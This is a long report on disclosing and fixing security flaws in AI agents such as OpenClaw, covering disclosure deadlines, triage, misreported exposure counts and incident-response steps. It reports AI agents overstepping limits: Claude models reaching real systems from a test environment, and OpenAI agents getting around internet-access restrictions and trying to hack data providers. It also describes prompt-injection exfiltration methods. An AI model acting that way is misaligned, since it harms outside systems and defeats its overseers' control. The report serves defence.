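| Early notice without details | Operators who can take a service offline | Maintainers, who face questions before they have a fix |
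| Proof and a proposed fix with each report | Maintainers | Finders who can't program or can't test safely |
| Funded repair | Maintainers and the people who use their software | Projects too small or obscure to qualify |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual 90-day embargo to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes and that flaws are less likely to stay secret for months. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no numbers.

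Shorter deadlines don't give maintainers more working hours, so Anthropic also offers them help. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company agrees on a pace with the maintainers before sending many reports to one project, and includes a candidate patch where it can. It may grant another 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic has struggled to keep to its own deadlines. In November 2026 it still had unpublished serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days.

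OpenAI has no fixed deadline for publishing flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the maintainer's consent before publication. OpenAI may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or doesn't act diligently, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it expected its models to find more complex bugs, which would take longer to repair.

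If both companies find the same flaw in an agent, the maintainer may have to fix it within 30 days to meet one company's deadline, even though the other sets none. OpenAI's open-ended policy gives a volunteer more time for a difficult repair, but operators then depend on OpenAI to judge whether the maintainer is trying hard enough.

Early notice, such as Project Zero's public list of its reports, discloses that a flaw exists but not how it works. For an agent, it is useful if it includes a step operators can take, such as closing remote access until the patch arrives. Operators would learn almost nothing from a bare warning that OpenClaw has an unpublished flaw, because it had at least one every day in early 2026.

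Tarreau does nearly the opposite, releasing the fix at once and leaving unnecessary details out of the note that accompanies the code. This slows careless attackers, though skilled ones can read the code. It can also mislead operators, who may postpone an update if nothing in its description suggests a security problem.

Requiring proof shifts work from the maintainer to the finder. The kernel's developers won't process a report without an exact version. They also require a reproducer and strongly encourage a tested fix. For exposed agents, a project should ask for proof from the finder's own copy, because otherwise it may encourage people to attack strangers' servers. Maintainers also have to review the proposed fix carefully. Dahlman noted that in simple tests, models produced code that was both correct and secure only about half the time.

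Money helps most directly with the shortage of people. OpenClaw lists full-time maintainers from Tencent, engineering time from NVIDIA, and AI services and security tools from OpenAI. Anthropic offers free scanning to critical open-source projects and six months of free access to eligible maintainers. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway that calls for sustained investment in automated repair and large-scale coordination of patches. But most existing help goes to well-known projects, and free scanning without paid reviewers could make the backlog longer.

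### Who answers for an AI finder

During the oss-security discussion, Bachmeyer began to suspect that ROI AI's messages came from a machine. Maintainers increasingly have this doubt, which matters because they need someone who can answer questions, keep an embargo and take responsibility for any damage.

The person who ran the agent should normally be responsible for the report, because they chose the target and decided to send it. Linux kernel documentation requires reporters to be available to explain their findings and run more tests, and maintainers may abandon the report if they can't. It also instructs AI assistants to put a temporary section listing the recipients at the top of each report and leave it for the reporter to remove, so a person has to open the report before it goes out.

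OpenAI and Anthropic accept a similar duty for their own research. An OpenAI security engineer reviews each flaw that an automated system finds before the company reports it, and Anthropic generally has a researcher confirm its findings. OpenAI's policy also lets it credit a discovery to a system or agent. That is harmless as long as the report also names a contact person, who is needed because an agent can't be held to an agreement.

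The developer bears more responsibility when an agent goes beyond its task. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Its later article, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real.

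Anthropic had built the models and run the tests, so it was clear who should investigate. Responsibility is harder to divide when a customer runs the agent. Suppose a customer asks an agent to test their own copy of OpenClaw, and the agent also attacks a stranger's. The customer should stop the agent, tell the stranger what happened and keep the logs. The developer should find out why the agent went beyond its target, because only the developer can correct the model for everyone. If the customer had told the agent to test every copy it could find, the customer would bear most of the blame.

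A platform that hosts agents or collects their reports can require a named contact for each account, limit how many reports each account sends, and suspend accounts that repeatedly report nonexistent flaws. It can also spot the same report arriving from many accounts, which a single maintainer may miss. But it usually can't tell whether a finding is true or whether the user had permission to test, so the person who ran the agent should remain responsible for checking both.

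### Triage for a project with two maintainers

Suppose two people maintain an agent in their spare time. Each has ten hours a week for security, and together they receive six reports a day, or 42 a week. If the proportions match OpenClaw's, about 24 would be invalid, 17 valid and one undecided. If a third of the valid flaws are reported twice, as Bagnall estimates for Samba, the 17 valid reports describe about 13 different flaws.

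The times below are assumptions, and a real project should replace them with its own. Another assumption is that a first look is enough to close half of the invalid reports and match the four duplicates to the original reports, which leaves 26 to reproduce.

| Weekly task | Number | Time if reports only describe the flaw | Time if reports include a reproducer, tested fix and draft advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
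| First look | 42 reports | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Reproducing the flaw | 26 reports | 13 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Writing or reviewing the fix | 13 flaws | 26 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Advisory and release | 13 flaws | 6.5 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Total | | 49 hours | 19.8 hours |

If reports contained only bare descriptions, the two would fall 29 hours further behind every week. With complete reports they could just keep up, provided nobody was ill and nothing urgent happened. So the most useful thing they can do is write a report form that asks for the exact version, the settings, a reproducer and a proposed fix. They should still accept a short report from someone who can't program, especially if attackers may already be using the flaw.

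They also need a page like OpenClaw's that states whom the agent trusts and which settings are unsafe by choice, so they can quickly close reports of expected behaviour. Complaints about unsafe defaults should go on an ordinary public list of improvements instead.

One maintainer can read new reports for a week while the other works on fixes, and then they swap. The reader shouldn't rely on the severity a reporter claims, but should still open every report marked critical on the day it arrives. OpenClaw published only 14 of its 109 critical reports, but that is still about one every eight days. The maintainers should first fix any flaw attackers are already using, and then flaws that let someone without a login control an agent on its default settings. Flaws that require an existing login or an unusual setting can usually wait.

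The reader should also note what each flaw requires and what it gives an attacker. In the OpenClaw attack, one flaw gave the attacker a token and another required one. Comparing notes on the two reports would have shown that the flaws could be used together. The same notes help to find shared causes. If a report shows that one chat channel trusts display names, the maintainers should check all the other channels before more reports arrive.

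AI can help with this sorting. Walton (2026) relayed Anthropic's suggestions to use models to group duplicates, do a first check of each report and draft patches, but only in projects with thorough tests. Bachmeyer warned that a model may discard a real flaw or fail to recognise an invented one. OpenClaw's skill marketplace has had a similar problem with automated checks. Of more than 700 moderation issues its team closed in a month, around 460 were appeals from authors whose work the system had wrongly flagged. The two maintainers could let a model group and summarise reports, but a person should decide whether to close one.

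Maintainers who still can't keep up can borrow some of the kernel's limits. A new reporter sends one report and waits for a reply before sending more, and the maintainers drop a report if the reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days. They can also publish their waiting time and ask companies that send many reports to slow down or supply a reviewer. Meanwhile, they should tell users to keep the control panel off the public internet, which stops strangers from reaching many of the flaws still in the queue.

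## Publishing a finding and checking how it is reported

Many operators never get a private warning about an exposed agent, but a public report can reach them through a news story or a notice from their employer. Journalists and researchers also reuse the report's figures, often without reading the original, so vague wording can lead to false claims.

### What a public report should contain

Suppose a team scans the internet for one agent's control panel. The table compares vague wording with wording that readers can check and act on. All the examples are invented.

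| Item | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Date and method | "Our research found" | "On 3 March, we checked one port on every IPv4 address and matched the page title" |
| Unit counted | "4,000 agents" | "4,000 addresses, some of which may run more than one agent" |
| Claim | "4,000 exposed agents" | "All 4,000 replied, and 40 of a random 500 opened without a login, but we did not look for break-ins" |
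| People notified | "We contacted affected parties" | "We told the maintainer on 4 March and gave the addresses to Shadowserver on 5 March" |
| Details withheld | No mention | "We will not publish the addresses, and will describe the flaw 30 days after the patch" |
| Advice | "Stay vigilant" | "Block the panel's port from the internet today, then install the patch" |

Researchers most need to state whether they counted reachable, open or hacked agents, because the last two groups may be far smaller than the first. A team that didn't look for break-ins should say so in the same sentence as the total, since a reporter may copy only that sentence. Publishing the notification dates lets readers see whether the maintainer had time to respond, and saves other researchers from sending the same warnings.

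The advice should also fit the problem. Infosecurity Magazine relayed four steps that SecurityScorecard recommended alongside its February 2026 count, including giving agents only the access they need and watching for prompt injection. These steps are sensible for any agent, but they don't include taking the control panel off the public internet or installing the January patches, which the owners of the exposed panels most needed to do.

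### Warning operators without helping attackers

A public warning reaches attackers as well as operators, but some attackers can find exposed panels without one. One OpenClaw honeypot, for example, drew probes within minutes. *Clawdbot gateway attacks expose weak assumptions in agent access*, NHI Mgmt Group's summary of research by Pillar Security, reports that attackers impersonated OpenClaw's legitimate clients and tried to make the gateway use an older version of its protocol.

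The attackers who gain most from publication are those who don't yet know how to find a panel or get into it. A finder can therefore publish the number of exposed panels and the fix while withholding the search terms, the addresses and the attack steps. Operators rarely need these details to protect themselves.

Organisations can also pass a public warning on to people the finder could not identify. For example, the University of Hong Kong's IT office posted the security alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* for its users. A student who runs an agent on a rented server might see it.

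The alert reported more than 900 "unauthenticated instances". Censys found about 1,000 reachable panels in late January, and most of those it found a few days later required a token. So the 900 may well have been a count of reachable panels, mislabelled as unauthenticated. The advice to operators would be the same either way, but people who check the figure and find it exaggerated may take the next warning less seriously.

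When the finder can't reach most owners, the case for an early warning is strong if owners can protect themselves without knowing how the flaw works, for example by closing a port. The case is much weaker if only one company's panel is open, because naming the company would point attackers to it and a general warning probably wouldn't help. The finder should then keep trying to reach the company or its hosting provider, and publish after somebody has closed the panel.

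The effect of a public warning is hard to measure. According to SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner, the number of systems exposed to a flaw usually falls after the first scan, but the total for OpenClaw kept rising as more people installed it. Thousands of owners could have closed their panels without the total falling.

### How 28,663 addresses became 28,000 break-ins

On 9 February 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that SecurityScorecard had found exposed OpenClaw panels on 28,663 addresses in 76 countries. TechRadar later used the same number to make a much stronger claim in *'The math is simple'*, as did Çelebi (2026) on 23 April in *Hackers exploit vulnerabilities in OpenClaw to control 28,000 systems*.

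| Source | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE | "28,663 unique IP addresses hosting exposed OpenClaw control panels" | Strangers could reach the panels |
| TechRadar's headline | "give hackers full control of 28,000+ systems" | Attackers could take over every machine |
| Çelebi | "compromising more than 28,000 systems worldwide" | Attackers had already broken into every machine |

TechRadar's headline makes a stronger claim than its article, which describes about 63% of the deployments as apparently vulnerable. Even if correct, that share would be about 18,000 addresses. The article also applies SecurityScorecard's 63% figure to remote code execution, for which the company had flagged only 12,812 instances. According to the article, attackers could take over these machines "without user interaction", but the best known of the three flaws works only if the owner clicks a link.

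Çelebi's article includes the claim that attackers had entered all 28,663 addresses, but nothing in it supports this. Its second paragraph correctly describes them as places where anyone could reach a control panel. The article has the same figures and many of the same quotations as TechRadar's, in nearly the same order, so one probably drew on the other or both used the same source.

SecurityScorecard had not reported 28,000 break-ins. Turner said there was no shortage of attackers who would want to target the panels "if they aren't already", and predicted that somebody would try to use them to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Turner would not have needed to predict this if attackers already controlled the machines.

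But the company's announcement did make the mistake easier, because it described 549 instances as "correlated with prior breach activity". This meant only that the organisations hosting them appeared in records of past breaches. SiliconANGLE took the figure to show that attackers had already compromised some of the systems, and Infosecurity Magazine introduced it as evidence that such attacks were "already occurring". If SecurityScorecard had explained the figure in the same sentence, reporters would have been less likely to read it as a count of hacked agents.

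Çelebi's figures were also more than ten weeks old, and the article doesn't give the date of the scan. SecurityScorecard had since replaced the 63% with 35.4%. A company that revises a figure can add a dated correction to the original announcement and write to the outlets that used it.

An exaggerated claim can also end up in a database that researchers use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which might. One AI-generated entry, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, states that researchers had confirmed "data breaches and system takeovers across multiple countries" and classifies the event as an incident. Attackers had done harm through OpenClaw, for instance by spreading malware, so the classification may be right. But the entry names no victims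 and doesn't separate these attacks from the tens of thousands of exposed systems in its title. Someone counting incidents in the database could mistake a scan that found exposed systems for a mass break-in. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

### Two vulnerabilities in the wrong product

Scholarly papers can contain similar errors. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is a survey that uses OpenClaw as a case study. It states that researchers had disclosed two critical vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-6514, by January, and describes the first as access to the gateway without a login.

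Both vulnerabilities are in other software. NIST's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test MCP servers. Versions before 0.14.1 required no login between two parts of the tool, so an outsider could make it run commands. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could exploit versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 to run commands on the user's computer.

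The dates also rule out OpenClaw, because the two records appeared on 13 June and 9 July 2025 and the project that became OpenClaw only got its first name on 24 November. Qi and colleagues give the correct severity scores, 9.4 and 9.6 out of 10, so a reviewer who checked only the scores would have found nothing wrong. The journal received the survey on 1 February and accepted it on 9 April, and peer review did not catch the error.

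Such an error can mislead the people who have to fix the flaws. An OpenClaw owner who also uses an old copy of mcp-remote is at risk, but might think updating OpenClaw is enough. A developer who uses MCP Inspector but not OpenClaw might ignore the warning. Tenable's *Agentic AI security* lists three early vulnerabilities in OpenClaw itself: CVE-2026-25253, CVE-2026-24763 and CVE-2026-25157. It treats control interfaces that owners exposed by mistake as a separate problem.

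Anyone who cites a CVE can avoid this error by opening its record and checking the product, the affected versions and the date. The record may also help correct a common misunderstanding about severity scores, which describe how bad an attack could be, not whether one has happened. For example, the mcp-remote flaw scored 9.6, but CISA noted on the day of publication that it knew of no exploitation.

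### Turning findings into rules

Few operators will read hundreds of advisories, so a commentator can help by finding a rule that covers many of them. The best-known rule for agents, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is that an agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads content that a stranger could have written, and can send information out. An attacker could then use prompt injection, for instance in an email, to make the agent send them the owner's files. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three.

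An agent that summarises an inbox has to read private messages, including some from strangers. The owner can make the agent safer by removing its ability to send email and open web addresses. The agent can still write a draft for the owner to check and send.

Willison's later posts, collected as *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recommend cutting off outgoing communication because this usually reduces an agent's usefulness the least. They also show how easily a developer can leave a gap. Anthropic let Claude open links on pages it had already visited. Ayush Paul, who found the weakness, built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them, which recorded the name in the site's log. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow such links.

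Memory makes the rule harder to apply. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* points out that a malicious instruction from a forwarded message may still be in OpenClaw's memory a week later. So an owner who removes the agent's web access while it reads strangers' messages may still be at risk after restoring it for another task.

Newer defences may eventually make the rule less necessary. In August 2026, Anthropic published tests of auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that blocks actions it judges dangerous. An outside company made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. In another test, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89%. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for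 approval but wanted more independent evidence, because an agent might still install a malicious program that steals data. The results apply only to Claude Code, so someone who runs OpenClaw with another model can't rely on them.

Willison's rule is about prompt injection and does little to protect an open control panel. An intruder in the panel can read the agent's answers and turn disabled tools back on, so the owner has to close the panel first.

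In its February 2026 investigation, MITRE examined four OpenClaw cases: the exposed control interfaces, a poisoned add-on skill, the malicious-link flaw, and a web page that planted lasting instructions in an agent. It described them using ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS gives each technique a standard name, so defenders can see what different attacks have in common. The most common techniques in these cases were prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration.

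MITRE also marks a technique as "demonstrated" if researchers have shown that it works, or "realized" if attackers have used it. Most techniques in the OpenClaw table are only demonstrated. The realized ones include tampering with software that an agent depends on and sending data out through an agent's tools. News reports would be less confusing if they made the same distinction.

The investigation is less useful as a repair guide. MITRE lists the remedy for changes to an agent's configuration, one of the most common techniques, as "Still Under Investigation". MITRE's table covers only emerging techniques, so it includes measures such as human approval but leaves out logins and firewalls, which would have stopped the attack on the exposed interfaces at the start. MITRE also calls seven of the techniques unique to OpenClaw but says that all of them had appeared "elsewhere in the wild", so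 it is unclear how new they are.

### What OpenClaw users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines the problems that users and developers describe in their own words. The team collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models narrowed these to 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. The team also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled security-related in OpenClaw's code repository.

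The researchers then matched each report to entries in a standard list of software weaknesses. One report could match several entries, and they found 521 matches in total.

| Category | Matches | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open gateways, weak logins or agents that exceed their permissions |
| Leaked data | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files that appear where they shouldn't |
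| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside content that changes what the agent does |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% | Untrusted skills and plugins |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services that accept connections too widely |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Agents that waste money or computing power |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs or alerts |

The access category is the largest, but it includes very different problems. One user complained that an agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, which can happen even if no stranger can reach the control panel. Reports of exposed panels could fall under either the access or the network category, so the study doesn't show how common they were.

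Some posts also repeat the news. The researchers quote one that warns of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", the same figure as in the University of Hong Kong's alert. This suggests that public warnings reached users, but the post isn't independent evidence that the figure was right. Other posts describe problems that no internet scan would find, such as one user's agent getting stuck in a loop overnight and using about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

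The percentages measure what people discussed, not how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does. The filter may also have missed many relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but with a sample of that size, about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. The models rejected more than 20,000 posts, so they could have missed around 300, almost twice as many as the study kept. The researchers acknowledge that their counts are lower bounds.

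Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 pieces of advice from the Reddit comments. Of these, 27% were to limit what the agent can access, 17% to isolate it from the rest of the computer, and 10% to restrict its network connections. They argue that users give this advice because OpenClaw lacks strong enough protections, and that developers should build them in. Their argument is reasonable, although experienced users give much the same advice about other software.

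### Who pays for the counting

Many of the companies that publish counts of exposed agents also sell protection against them. SecurityScorecard ended its article by offering access to its data and custom threat reports. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* mentions "a growing number" of exposed instances, many without encryption, while describing the company's own products for finding them. It gives no figure there, so readers can't check the claim.

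This interest can affect a company's reports even if the company invents nothing, because choices of method and wording that raise a total also make the problem look more urgent to potential customers.

The companies can reply that few others pay for this work. Scanning the whole internet every day requires servers and staff, including people to answer complaints, and the owners of exposed agents aren't going to fund it. All the OpenClaw totals compared earlier relied on data from commercial scanning or security companies, even the one from an independent blog. Zhou and colleagues used commercial databases to find MCP servers for their academic study. Without these companies, the public would know much less about exposed agents.

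Commercial researchers have also published findings that made the problem look smaller, such as Censys's observation about tokens. So a company's commercial interest is a reason to check its method, not to dismiss its results. Companies could make checking easier by letting outside researchers test a random sample of the results. They could also let operators look up their own addresses for free, which would show that the count helps people who aren't customers.

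Researchers can sometimes investigate without a scanner by using records that other services publish. In September 2026, a team led by the research organisation Transluce used the public logs of urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access since at least 6 March. While looking for ordinary data, the agents also tried to hack three data providers, including an Australian government health website. The researchers linked two of these attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They released their data and marked which evidence was weaker. Earlier that month, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) had reported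 similar discoveries by the Nightingale collective, along with criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed such activity itself. On the day Transluce published, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the infiltration probably overlaps with the activity they found, but they saw no evidence that the attempts in the public logs had succeeded.

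## Closing an exposed agent and verifying the fix

A public warning protects people only if somebody closes the exposed agent. Blocking access to the control panel is quick and keeps new visitors out, but it does nothing about anyone who got in earlier, so most of the operator's work comes afterwards. Maintainers, hosting companies and governments can make that work easier or prevent the exposure, although it is hard to measure how much they have achieved.

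### What an intruder keeps after the port closes

Suppose a web designer runs an OpenClaw agent on a rented server. She has linked it to her email, her WhatsApp account and a cloud account that holds her clients' websites. A mistake in her proxy settings leaves the control panel exposed to the internet. On the fourth day, a stranger opens it and copies the stored credentials. On the ninth day, her hosting provider warns her, and she blocks the port within ten minutes.

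The stranger no longer needs the port, because they can use the copied credentials to connect to the email provider, WhatsApp and the cloud company from their own computer. This traffic doesn't pass through the designer's server, so her firewall can't block it and her agent's logs won't show it.

| What the stranger copied | What they can still do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Email token | Read her mail and reset passwords on her other accounts | Withdrawing the agent's access in her email settings and deleting any forwarding rules she didn't create |
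| WhatsApp session | Read new messages and write to her contacts as her | Logging out the linked device from her phone |
| Cloud key | Read clients' files, start servers at her expense and create more keys | Deleting the key and everything the stranger created with it |
| Gateway token | Nothing for now, but they could control the agent if she reopens the panel | Replacing the token and restarting the gateway |

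She should secure the email account first. Otherwise, the stranger might be able to reset the cloud account's password by email and get back in. Changing the email password may not be enough, since the agent usually has its own token and some providers keep such tokens valid after a password change.

The stranger may have reached more than the agent's linked accounts. According to Techzine, an intruder with full access to the machine's files can also reach remote-login keys, browser profiles and password manager databases. The designer therefore has to replace every credential the agent could read, including ones she never gave it. She can't get back the messages and files the stranger copied, but she can warn her clients and contacts.

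An operator may never find out whether anyone copied anything. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) found such scanning in 14 days of logs from one small web server that nobody would consider a valuable target. An operator whose panel opened without a login should therefore assume that somebody took its secrets. If strangers could see only a login page, the operator has less to do, provided the software was up to date and the logs show no unexpected logins.

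### The operator's steps

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* divides the work into containing the intrusion, replacing credentials, checking logs and settings, and collecting evidence. It doesn't cover stored memory or scheduled tasks, and it leaves the logs until after the credentials, by which time a restart may have erased them. A safer order is:

1. Cut off public access. Block the port in the hosting company's firewall, turn off any tunnel or proxy that leads to the panel, and stop the gateway. OpenClaw also advises turning off risky direct messages and removing any entry that lets everyone write to the agent. An intruder who could change the settings may have added themselves as an allowed sender, and could then give the agent orders over chat without using the panel.

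2. Copy the logs and chat transcripts to another machine. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart. The transcripts can show what the intruder asked for and what the agent did, which helps the operator decide whom to warn. An intruder who controlled the server may have edited them, so compare them with the login records that the email and cloud companies keep.

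3. Cancel every credential the agent could reach. Use a different device, in case the intruder's software is still running on the server. Include the gateway's own token, any copies on other computers, and the keys for language models. Keep the new credentials out of the agent until the final test, because a leftover task could send them to the intruder.

4. End linked messaging sessions. WhatsApp treats the agent as an extra device, so the owner has to log it out from the phone. Slack and Discord bots use tokens, which the owner has to replace on those services.

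5. Update the software. Closing the port doesn't protect versions before 2026.1.29 from the malicious-link flaw, as the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* makes clear. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* describes four later flaws, patched on 23 April, that attackers could combine to steal data and install backdoors. Updating doesn't remove a backdoor that is already there. If the intruder could run commands as an administrator, it is safer to build a new server and move over only files the operator can check.

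6. Require a login and limit who can reach the gateway. OpenClaw's *Exposure runbook* recommends an identity-checking proxy for anyone who needs public access. The proxy has to be the only route to the gateway, or strangers can go around it. For most people, a private network that contains only their own devices is simpler. OpenClaw describes direct use over the public internet as suitable only for "rare, high-risk deployments".

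7. Inspect the agent's skills, memory and scheduled tasks, along with its paired devices and the commands it may run without asking. An intruder can leave a task that runs a week later, or a sentence in the agent's memory that makes it forward every invoice. Compare these with a backup from before the exposure. If there isn't one, start with an empty memory and reinstall only the skills the owner recognises.

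8. Test from outside, then give the agent its new credentials.

The third step takes longest for people who don't remember what they connected. The runbook lists what to record before opening an agent to other machines, including its chat channels, its tools and the outside credentials it can use. An operator who makes this list in advance won't have to reconstruct it after a break-in. Newer versions also make the inspection easier, because the July release added a page for recent background tasks and a clearer history of scheduled jobs (OpenClaw, 2026).

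### Testing the repair

The operator should test from a network with no special access to the server, for example on a phone with Wi-Fi and any VPN turned off. A laptop at home may have a private route to the agent, so it can't show what a stranger would see. The operator should try the domain name, the IP address and every port that the gateway or proxy used.

When checking a fix, getting no reply from the control panel is better than getting a login page. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 2026.4.21 that let anyone read part of the panel's configuration without a valid token, even with login enabled. An operator who saw the login page would probably have thought the panel was safe.

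The operator should also check that the gateway rejects the old token. OpenClaw lets people keep the token elsewhere and put only a reference to it in the settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026), rated 9.2 out of 10, describes how versions before 2026.4.15 read the token only at startup. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026), a gateway could keep accepting the old token until somebody restarted it. If the designer had replaced a token stored this way and reopened the panel without restarting the gateway, the stranger's copy could still have worked.

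OpenClaw's built-in security check also helps find problems such as a missing gateway login, exposed browser control and files that other users of the machine can read. OpenClaw recommends running it after every change to the network settings. But the check runs on the server, so it may not detect that a router or a separate proxy lets strangers reach the gateway. The operator should also repeat the outside test after the next restart, because a container can publish its old port again when it starts.

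A company has a harder job because it may not know about every agent its staff run. Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, told Sabin that companies were already struggling to keep track of their software before employees began building their own AI applications. CyberDesserts says a scan of a company's registered addresses won't find an agent on an employee's personal cloud account, even if the agent holds work credentials. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard advises companies to consider suppliers whose staff may be trying out these tools.

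The person who reported the exposure can check that the panel no longer responds, but can't see whether the operator replaced the keys. They should therefore record that the panel was unreachable on the date they checked, not that the agent is secure.

### What maintainers can do for everyone

Maintainers can build some of these steps into the software. OpenClaw made many such changes in 2026, including requiring a login and refusing to start an exposed gateway without one. Its release notes show that many other parts also needed protection.

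Some changes replaced unsafe defaults. In version 2026.2.12, OpenClaw began requiring a login for the service that lets an agent operate a web browser, even for requests from the same machine. If the operator hadn't set up a login, the software created a token automatically. A safe default is better than a warning because it protects operators even if they don't understand the risk.

Other changes made the software stop when something went wrong. Since 10 March, OpenClaw has denied access if the gateway can't retrieve its own login secret. According to OpenClaw, a test version at the end of March extended this approach to add-ons, so that installing one fails if the built-in scan finds seriously dangerous code or can't finish. The same version stopped automatically trusting some local connections when a proxy handles the login. That automatic trust was another case of the mistake O'Reilly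 found in January.

Strict rules can cause trouble for existing users. Users can still install the blocked add-ons with an option whose name warns that it is dangerous, and those who need a particular add-on may get into the habit of using that option. In version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw began rejecting settings that allowed only listed senders but had an empty list. Some users had lost entries from these lists, so their agents silently ignored messages after an upgrade. The same version could restore the missing entries from its pairing records.

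Maintainers therefore need to plan how existing installations will move to the safer settings. OpenClaw (2026) automatically moved settings from the folders that older product names had used, so users didn't have to set up the agent again. Such a move is also a good time to check for unsafe settings, since copying them unchanged would preserve the exposure. For example, the software could keep the user's conversations but refuse remote connections until the user confirms a login.

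An intruder can also gain lasting access when a new phone or computer is paired. According to OpenClaw, a test version in May hid the commands and permissions of newly paired devices until the owner approved them. Since July, when a user asks for a scannable code to pair a phone, OpenClaw no longer stores the one-time pairing secret in the chat history, where an intruder who copied old conversations could find it.

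The release notes show what the maintainers changed but not how many operators installed the changes. The maintainers may not learn about operators who never update, because OpenClaw's *Incident response* lists vulnerability reports, public discussions and automated code checks among the signals the project monitors, but not internet scans. Maintainers could use a scanning company's results to find the most common unsafe settings and change those defaults first.

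Fixing flaws one at a time also leaves the agent with broad access to its owner's accounts. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a security layer for companies that use OpenClaw, works outside the agent to limit what it can reach. According to CyberDesserts, it isolates the agent, enforces rules on its actions and restricts its outgoing connections. These controls could limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw, but a stolen email token would still work elsewhere.

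### Hosting companies and registries

Hosting companies can reach many operators at once. About half of the OpenClaw agents that CyberDesserts found on 31 March were on three Chinese cloud services, with roughly 14,000 on Tencent, 12,000 on Alibaba and 5,400 on Baidu. If the three companies had scanned their own networks, they could have used customers' accounts to warn operators whom an outside researcher could not identify.

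Hosting companies can also prevent the exposure. Many offer ready-made server images, which let a customer start an agent without installing it by hand. A safe image would give each server a different login token and keep the gateway's port closed to the internet. An unsafe default affects every customer who uses the image, but the hosting company can correct it once for all future customers.

A hosting company could announce a date for closing the port on existing servers, and close it sooner if a panel opens without a login. It should let customers who need public access explain how they protect it.

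A registry of MCP servers could attempt a handshake with each listed server and show whether it requires credentials. It shouldn't call the server's tools as part of this check. Since some public servers are open on purpose, the label should describe the access rather than call every open server unsafe.

A skill registry can scan uploads and remove harmful ones. According to CyberDesserts, the security company Snyk found prompt injection risk in 36% of the skills available for OpenClaw. That figure may include harmless skills, since any skill that reads web pages can pass on an attacker's text. Removing a malicious skill from the registry protects new users but leaves it on the machines of people who already installed it. The agent's software could check installed skills against a public list of withdrawn ones and switch off any that match.

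### Government warnings and restrictions

Governments mostly responded with warnings. Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity warned about the critical OpenClaw vulnerabilities fixed in January. According to Techzine, the centre stressed that the agent needs access to root files, login data and all system files. Many owners do give it that much access, but the software doesn't need it, because an operator can run it in a container with only a few folders. Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, passed on the April warning and an estimate of 65,000 to 180,000 exposed servers.

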